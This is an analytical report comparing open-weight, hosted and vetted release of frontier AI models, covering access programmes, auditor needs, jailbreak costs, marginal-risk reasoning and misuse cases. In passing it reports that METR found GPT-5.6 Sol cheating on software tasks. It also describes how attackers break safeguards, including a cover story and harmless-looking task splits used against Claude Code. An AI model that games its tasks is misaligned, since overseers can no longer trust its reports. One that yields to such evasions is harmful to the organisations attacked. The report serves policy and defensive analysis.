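The test was demanding, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But it measured the worst that OpenAI could do in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods and data. For example, someone could fine-tune gpt-oss on answers from a model that didn't exist when OpenAI ran the test. A developer therefore needs some margin between its worst-case result and the level it considers unacceptable. Tse and colleagues make the same argument for setting stricter limits on open models than on closed ones.

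Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Moonshot AI's comparison measured Kimi's hacking skill after the removal, but not after an attempt to restore it. The company could fine-tune the released model on hacking tasks and record how much training it took to get back to 90.5%. If a day's work were enough, the removal would offer little protection except against casual users.

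### What downloadable weights make possible

The same lack of control also has benefits. Some safety research, such as tracing which internal signals lead a model to deceive or refuse, requires access to the weights. Outsiders can do this research on DeepSeek's R1, but they need the company's permission to do it on a closed model. With downloaded weights, they can also repeat a developer's tests on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change a hosted model between experiments. Most of the evidence on filtering and tampering comes from models whose weights the researchers had.

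Privacy is the clearest benefit for many organisations. A hospital can process patients' records on its own computers without sending them to anyone. With a hosted model, it has to trust the provider's promises about storage, and Anthropic changed its storage rules twice in 2026. Downloaded weights also let a clinic with a poor internet connection keep working offline.

Local control also protects users from decisions made elsewhere. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, customers around the world lost access to it within hours. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model remotely. A company that fine-tunes Kimi can use the result for as long as it likes and adapt the model to a language or profession that the original developer had no commercial reason to serve.

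Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot AI argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Moussouris's complaint about Fable 5 supports this, since the model's safeguards blocked legitimate repair work that an open model would do. But attackers can use the same model to search the same software, so whether defenders come out ahead depends partly on how quickly they install fixes, which may take a small organisation months.

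Open weights also spread power beyond a few companies. Several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, and governments and universities can build on it without a contract with its developer. Tse and colleagues particularly stress this benefit for developing countries. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, has an interest in the argument because it publishes open-weight models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the case for hosted access.

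These benefits are uneven. A small clinic that wants privacy can't afford the chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it will have to use a much weaker model. People who use Kimi through a host give up privacy, because the host can read their requests. And downloading a model doesn't give anyone the means to train the next one, since only a few companies and governments can afford to.

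## Access limited to vetted users and researchers

Defenders and researchers can use an open-weight model for work that a closed model's safeguards would block. A developer can give some of them much of that freedom without publishing the weights, by choosing who gets access and keeping the model on its own computers.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this idea its name. Structured access lets people use a model under controlled conditions without giving them its weights. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

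Limiting access to vetted users requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who want it for that purpose. It could instead remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model less useful to medical students. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Hosting the model provides most of this second kind of control because users never receive the model file.

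Shevlane was responding to a debate about which parts of a model to publish and which to keep secret. Selective secrecy works for facts, such as a patient's records, but poorly for tools, because anyone who knows enough to use a tool at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane doesn't count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access either, since the smaller versions were worse at everything and anyone could modify them.

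A model's host can also offer different terms to different kinds of users. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this for cybersecurity, where an attacker and a penetration tester may send the same request.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

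In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most of the partners are organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access.

A week later, partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5, so vetting gives partners fewer blocked requests rather than a more capable model. The permission is also limited by subject. At launch, Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Glasswing partners and planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking safeguards. TrustList's software directory listing *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a Life Sciences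 Verification Program for the version released in November.

The vetted partners lost access along with everyone else during the June suspension, because Anthropic could not check nationality. After the first US organisations regained access, Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit the others, in the US and abroad.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla used the preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a patch and persuades users to install it, and Anthropic considers these steps the bottleneck. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

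### Anthropic's three tiers

In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation-only arrangement with a programme that security professionals can apply to join. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three tiers of access to the company's strongest models, including Mythos. Glasswing partners move to the highest tier. The table draws on the applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

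| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | A record of professional testing | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that the middle tier blocks |
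| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The penetration tester whose request Fable 5 blocked would need middle-tier access. To get it, the tester's firm would have to show, for example, an accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm would have to apply again for permission to use the model for clients. Those clients may receive finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not send the model requests or read its raw answers.

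Some activities are banned in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of members' use by default, though organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can do internal work without such records. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the extra access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

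Anthropic also shares some of the model's ability with people it hasn't vetted for hacking. In August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. The customer gets a list of flaws and possible patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That is probably right, although a list of flaws would also be useful to someone who submitted another company's code. The service is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership.

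### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company showed its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 US government security staff. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers (Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels of access. In its examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a program that demonstrates a published security flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the program for a test environment but won't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group for authorised break-in tests, also runs it against a live server.

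Anthropic gives vetted users the same underlying model as the public, with fewer safeguards, whereas OpenAI trained a separate version for its top level of access. At first the training mainly made that version more willing to help, and OpenAI didn't expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November, describes the latest version as also better at finding and fixing flaws, and trained to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. It went first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI had already restricted the advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

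OpenAI's June rules restrict trusted access to approved staff and internal work. Members may test somebody else's system if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not resell their access or build it into a product. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Members don't automatically get zero data retention, so OpenAI can normally examine what they did. In August OpenAI divided the wider programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). The names follow the industry's usual terms for defenders and authorised attackers.

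### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these programmes themselves, but the US government influenced who could use GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's first release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to do this before a launch.

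OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners. Accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' source spoke of "government-approved partners", and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also describes them as approved by the government. But OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Officials had a veto over a private company's customers if they could reject a name, but less influence if OpenAI only informed them.

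OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. An executive order signed that month had asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early access to powerful models before their wider release. But the request came two weeks after the government forced Fable 5 offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

The GPT-5.6 preview also restricted much more than Glasswing does. Anthropic keeps a few dangerous abilities from the public, while OpenAI withheld all of GPT-5.6, even with its safeguards, from people who wanted it for everyday tasks such as spreadsheets. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, saying it deprives customers, defenders and foreign partners of the best tools, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. The restriction was short, and FAR.AI used ordinary APIs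 to include GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison it published in July.

### What auditors and researchers ask for

Auditors need a different kind of access because they want to learn about the model itself. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that a lack of access often limited safety research and that access needs varied greatly between fields. They recommended research APIs that would give each project only the access it needed.

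*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors miss too much if they can only send a model requests and read its answers. It calls for "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal signals, which would let auditors try stronger attacks and fine-tune the model. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data and the developer's methods and test results.

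If the library's chatbot refuses to name the murderer, an auditor can't tell whether it knows the answer. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would settle the question. The same applies to a model that might know how to make a weapon.

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signals | Whether the model recognises a harmful request that its answer doesn't acknowledge | The signals help someone copy the model |
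| Fine-tuning | How dangerous a customer or thief could make the model | The altered model falls into the wrong hands |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when a jailbreak works perfectly | Anyone who gets into the auditor's account can misuse it |
| Classifier scores and rules | Which layer stopped an attack and which layers missed it | A leak shows attackers where to aim |

The developer can provide all of this without sending out the weights. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. That protects the model, but the researcher has to trust the developer to run the program faithfully. Alternatively, the developer could let a few trusted researchers examine the model more closely if they agree to keep the details secret.

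Government institutes have received the most access. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had given the US and UK institutes early versions of its safeguards, models with and without those safeguards, and live classifier scores. This cooperation continued in 2026 with the tests of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. These arrangements go well beyond black-box access, but they mostly concern safeguards against misuse and fall short of the full inspection that Casper and colleagues wanted.

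Access can also be limited by time. The UK institute had only a brief window to test Fable 5 before its launch. It made progress towards a universal jailbreak in that time, but it is not known whether the institute would have succeeded with another week.

After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and offered them computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them. Private evaluators also get access. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. That finding did not concern jailbreaks, which is a reason to give access to outsiders whose interests differ from the developer's.

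In the United States, developers still choose whether to grant this access. A university researcher whose work might embarrass a company has no right to see the internal signals of its model, and may find it easier to study an open-weight model.

### Gated downloads

A gated download, such as Meta's OPT-175B, gives approved researchers nearly all the access they ask for. They can examine every internal signal and fine-tune the model as they like, within the terms of a licence.

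The developer controls access only by checking users when they download the model. Nothing in the file restricts who can run it, so if an approved researcher gives a colleague a copy, it will work on the colleague's computer too. The developer receives no request that it could log or refuse, and may never learn that the copy exists. Cancelling the researcher's account only prevents further downloads. The developer could sue the researcher for breaking the licence, but a lawsuit can't recover copies that have already reached strangers.

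Shevlane reviews several attempts to build restrictions on use into the model file. A developer can require a software key that expires, or encrypt the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key stored in secure hardware. Another method makes the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. These measures can slow a casual copier, but the user's computer has to run the model, and Shevlane warns that a motivated attacker may still recover the model. He thinks these measures are worth developing mainly for products such as driverless cars, which can't rely on an internet connection.

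The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who is admitted | What they may do | What the developer records | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vetted tiers | Verified security professionals | Security work that the public models block | Requests and answers, with some exemptions | Anthropic withdraws it |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Approved individuals and organisations | Authorised internal security work | Requests and answers by default | OpenAI withdraws it |
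| Scans by Claude Security | Business customers | Receive lists of flaws and patches | The scans it runs | Anthropic closes the service |
| Government testing | Institutes that the developer works with | Attack the model and its safeguards | Whatever the two sides agree | The testing period closes |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | Anything the weights allow, subject to a licence | The application | It doesn't, for anyone who keeps a copy |

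A gated download suits a model whose leak the developer could tolerate. For a model with Mythos's abilities, a research API gives auditors less access but lets the developer correct a mistake.

### Weak points in the vetting

An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only loosely related to what they will do. Individuals who apply for Defense Access may have to show a passport and take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name and registration number. These checks should stop a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but not an employee of a real company who misuses its account.

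Applicants to the higher tiers must also show a professional history, which takes longer to fake. A small testing firm without other credentials must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A state intelligence service could build a front company that met these conditions. Anthropic also takes applicants' word for some of their security measures, such as background checks on staff. Vetting works best against people who lack patience and money, so the provider still has to monitor the users it admits.

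Thieves can avoid the vetting by stealing an approved account. To prevent this, both companies require logins that resist phishing (the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords). OpenAI has required them since June for individuals who use its most permissive models. Anthropic will extend its own rule to Defense Access on 15 December. Until then, members of that tier can use API keys, the secret codes that let software connect to the model, but must replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random time in a seven-day cycle will work for three and a half days on average. These measures don't stop an approved user from selling access. OpenAI bans resale by contract but can enforce the ban only if it notices the sale.

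Glasswing's first breach seems to have involved an insider. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using leaked information about how Anthropic had named or placed its earlier models. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for attacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

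Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed its restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems. It had found no sign that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The users did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access, but only once it knew whom to remove.

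David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk does grow with the number of users, as it does with the number of recipients of a gated download. If each of 2,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the incident doesn't establish that.

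With 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance would be about 7%. With a hundred firms of 75 users each, or 7,500 users in total, it would exceed 99.9%. Limits on each organisation reduce the damage one careless firm can do, but they don't keep the whole programme secure as it grows.

### Who gets left out

Smaller programmes are safer but exclude more defenders. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, or about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools even if they numbered only 200,000.

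The October tiers address part of this criticism. Moussouris complained in the summer that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Now an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply and expect an answer in two days. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, regardless of their skill at writing exploits. A one-person firm with no accreditation or public credits can't get it either, because the alternative route requires two certified testers.

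Defenders outside the United States also depend on the US government's cooperation. Glasswing included partners from many countries, but the US government helps review every application for the highest tier. A European company that tests power grids therefore needs that government's cooperation to use the best tool, and the events of June showed that the government can interrupt access for reasons unrelated to the customer.

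Anthropic offers help to some organisations that don't have direct access to Mythos. In October it began free security scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. For a volunteer who maintains a small program, a finished patch may be more useful than access to the model. But a scheduled scan is a poor substitute for direct access when a defender is in the middle of an attack and needs to ask its own questions.

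### Who decides

Vetted access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on which models they may use. Members need Anthropic's approval for each product or service they offer to customers using their vetted access. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so it may be judging its competitors' applications. Unsuccessful applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic reviews the new application too.

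Shevlane anticipated this objection, and one of several replies is that the developer need not make the rules. Governments could decide who may use a dangerous model, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and could require companies to give outside researchers access. The release of GPT-5.6 shows the difficulty with this reply, because government involvement added a second powerful decision-maker and the public still had no published criteria for judging either one. Anthropic itself has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, through a lasting and transparent process.

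Another reply is that open release distributes power less widely than it seems to. Everyone can use the model, but without gaining a say in how other people use it. A community that wanted to forbid some uses would find it harder once the weights were public. This is a fair point about what "democratising" AI means, but customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have no vote on the rules either. Shevlane accepts that structured access shares power only if some wider system of government controls that access.

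Finally, Shevlane doubts that the weak would benefit most if everyone had the same tools. Making handcuffs widely available mainly helps the police, who have the legal right to use them. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. The argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for software security. A small hospital needs no special authority to repair its own computers, and it may have no way to find the flaws without a good tool.

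An independent body, rather than each developer, could decide who gets access. Shevlane imagined a shared platform hosting many developers' models, where experts would apply common standards of access. In April Anthropic suggested that a third party might be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing, but in November it and OpenAI were still running their own programmes.

Competition may limit AI companies' power to decide who gets access sooner than regulation does. In early June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Five months later Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK institute found to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Security teams that Anthropic turns away and the attackers its vetting was meant to exclude can now use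 Kimi if they can afford the hardware or a hosting service.

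## Comparing the risks of the release options

The weights of a model that hacks about as well as Claude Mythos 5 are now public, and testers have broken the safeguards of most of the closed models they have studied closely. A developer may still gain some safety by keeping its weights private.

### The argument from broken safeguards

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Skilled people can break the safeguards of any closed model.
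2. A broken safeguard gives the attacker the model's dangerous abilities.
3. So anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from a closed model.
4. Open release gives attackers nothing more, so closed release has no safety advantage.

Step 1 is close to true. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and OpenAI expects its own models to have some. Step 2 mostly holds for the strongest models. They lose little accuracy on questions when jailbroken, though they may lose more on long tasks.

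Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because a safeguard that someone can break may still be hard to break. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break another's. FAR.AI's automated search found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A safeguard that takes a specialist's skill or thousands of dollars to break will stop most people. But the Grok result shows that keeping the weights private guarantees little protection when the provider's safeguards are weak.

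Step 4 leaves out what happens after someone breaks the safeguards. The provider of a hosted model can still notice the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness, which took Anthropic less than three weeks in the Amazon case. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model does so in private, and the modified model keeps working.

Suppose a jailbreak for a hosted model costs $14,000 to find and works for 30 days before the provider patches it. An attacker who needs a working jailbreak all year would have to find about 12, for a total of $168,000. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 cost less than $200 and only had to be done once. Sharing widens the gap, because the provider of a hosted model is likely to notice a jailbreak sooner when more people use it, while an altered open-weight model keeps working however many people use it.

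Detection and repair help more against a hacking campaign that needs hundreds of exchanges than against an attacker who needs only one answer, such as a recipe, which the provider can't take back once it's sent. A provider that neither monitors nor patches doesn't get these benefits. So closed release is safer, but how much safer depends on the provider, the task and what else the attacker could use.

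### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should measure what a release adds to existing dangers:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk from the best tools already available

If a newspaper review has already named the murderer in a detective novel, a library chatbot that reveals the name does little further damage.

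Their method starts with a specific threat, such as fraud by email. The analyst estimates how much of it there would be without the model and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release makes the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend themselves against the increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to the research of the time and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. This does not show that the risk was small, and the models then were far weaker than today's.

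The result of a risk comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Tse and colleagues would adjust a developer's precautions to how its open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One that equals them would get standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them would get still lighter precautions.

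This scale can understate the risk because it compares the models' abilities, not the help attackers can get from them. An open model equal to Fable 5 would not raise the best ability on the market, but it would give most attackers help that Fable 5's classifiers block. A better baseline is what an attacker can get from the closed model after paying for a jailbreak and risking a ban. Tse and colleagues come close to this baseline elsewhere, when they call the added risk minimal if a model only copies abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere".

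The baseline for marginal risk also rises as new models are released. If ten models in a row each raise an attack's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the chance has risen by 20 points in total. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with the newest ones, would show the trend.

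### Three attackers and three models

The numbers in this example are invented. Three attackers each want to break into two computer systems. The easy target is a clinic's server that nobody has updated, and the hard one is a bank's well-defended system. The attackers can use a strong closed model, a weak closed model, or an open-weight model some months behind the strong one. Each attacker makes one serious attempt per target.

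| | Strong closed model | Weak closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting past the safeguards and running it | $15,000 | $100 | $50 |
| Chance that it can break into the clinic | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that it can break into the bank | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the provider stops the attacker first | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The chance of success is the model's ability multiplied by the chance that nobody stops the attacker. For the strong closed model and the clinic, that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

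The thief has $100, the criminal gang $20,000 and the state agency $2 million. The agency can keep buying jailbreaks and opening accounts until it gets past the safeguards, so the provider only delays it. The next table shows each attacker's best chance before and after the release of the open-weight model.

| | Clinic, before | Clinic, after | Bank, before | Bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 40% (weak closed) | 80% (open) | 1.6% (weak closed) | 10% (open) |
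| Gang | 45% (strong closed) | 80% (open) | 20% (strong closed) | 20% (strong closed) |
| State agency | 90% (strong closed) | 90% (strong closed) | 40% (strong closed) | 40% (strong closed) |

At the clinic, the open release adds 40 points to the thief's chances and 35 to the gang's. At the bank, it adds 8.4 points to the thief's chances and nothing to the gang's, because the gang does better with a jailbroken strong model. The agency gains nothing at either target. The marginal risk therefore comes from the many attackers with little money and falls mostly on badly defended victims.

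Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to those of the model's developer. The thief is an ordinary user, who can download a version of the model from which a more skilled group has already removed the safeguards.

Changing the assumptions changes who gains:

- If the weak closed model's provider improves its safeguards until the thief can't afford to break them, the thief starts from zero, and the open release adds 80 points at the clinic instead of 40. Better safeguards on closed models thus increase the marginal risk of open ones.
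- If an equally good open-weight model is already available, a second one adds nothing for anybody.
- If the strong closed model's safeguards become unbreakable after the open release, the gang's chance at the bank falls from 20% to 10%, but its chance at the clinic stays at 80%. Safeguards on the best closed models protect only the abilities that open models don't yet have.

Closed releases have a marginal risk too. Before the strong closed model existed, the gang's best chances were 40% at the clinic and 1.6% at the bank, so releasing the model added 5 percentage points at the clinic and 18.4 at the bank.

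The example leaves out defenders, who could use the same open model to find and fix the clinic's flaws before the thief exploits them. It also assumes that open models are cheap to run, and there is good evidence that they are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, priced a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens would cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

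### The adaptation buffer

When a closed model shows a new dangerous ability, defenders can prepare before an open model has it. The adaptation buffer is the time from when defenders learn of the ability to when attackers can get it cheaply. Its length depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

For overall ability, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. The 64-day lag is the better measure of how long defenders had, while the 93-day lag shows how dated the best open model is now. Among the other models Raschka lists, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

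The lag appears to be longer in hacking than overall. In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the hacking lag at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3. In May, it had found an average overall lag of four months since the start of the year. AISI's July study found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

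In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warned that it couldn't predict from these findings whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that closed models had made in April.

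The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just under five months after Mythos 5, which it roughly matched in AISI's tests. Epoch AI's estimate predates Kimi, so open models may now be less than six months behind closed ones in hacking. But if the Mythos preview from April was already as skilled as Mythos 5, the lag was about seven months.

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide to real work. All these figures compare released models. As Raschka notes, a company may reach a score much earlier with an unreleased model, and if it tells nobody, defenders get no extra time to prepare.

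Whether a given buffer is long enough depends on how fast people can respond. If defenders need *A* months and the buffer lasts *B* months, they are exposed for

max(0, *A* − *B*) months

Suppose a developer takes two months to fix a flaw and a hospital takes another five to install the fix. A six-month buffer would leave the hospital exposed for one month, and a three-month buffer would leave it exposed for four. Cutting the installation time to one month would remove the exposure in both cases.

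Defenders seem to have used at least some of the time in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers then issued patches at record rates. But Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

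A patch can also help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a security fix becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster repairs won't protect people from such attacks unless the updates also reach them quickly.

The buffer helps less against biological weapons. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but new vaccines or rules for checking orders of synthetic DNA may take years. A few months' warning is then a small part of the time defenders need, so the buffer alone can't justify withholding a model that could help people make such weapons.

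### What the record of misuse shows

The best-known case involves a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that it was working for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords that didn't work.

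Anthropic noticed the activity in September, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The case supports both sides of the debate. The safeguards failed against a simple cover story, and some of the break-ins succeeded before the campaign ended. But it ended because of the provider's monitoring, and nobody could have shut it off remotely if it had run on downloaded weights.

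An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare describes a less skilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote the exploits and collected the data. Lawfare argues that the attacker could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on a private machine. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack, which makes the claim plausible for the larger open models.

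In November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advice on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let AI models carry out attacks step by step. Security testers originally built them for authorised work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

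A reseller sells access to a hosted model, so this part of the rise is misuse of closed models. The agency's statement doesn't show how many attackers used each route. The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools they could have had anyway, and that the change was in the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. The invented thief therefore benefits by breaking into badly defended systems more cheaply.

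Two months earlier, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Z.AI was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, shortly before the attacks increased, but the timing alone can't show which models the attackers used.

Published cases are a poor guide to whether criminals prefer open or closed models. Providers can find misuse of hosted models in their logs, but the victim of an attack with a downloaded model may see only that somebody broke in. Investigators might learn which model the attacker used if they seize a computer, find traces of the software or find the attacker boasting about the attack. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the growing evidence on AI in real cyberattacks to security analyses by AI companies, and companies that host models have the most data to analyse.

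Suppose, for illustration, that providers detect 20% of 1,000 attacks made with hosted models, and that investigators identify 2% of 3,000 attacks made with open-weight models.

| | Actual attacks | Share identified | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Open-weight models | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

In the record, misuse of hosted models would appear more than three times as common as misuse of open models, when it was really a third as common. Misuse of hosted models could also truly be more common, because they are easier to use and often more capable. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the record can't show which kind of misuse is more common.

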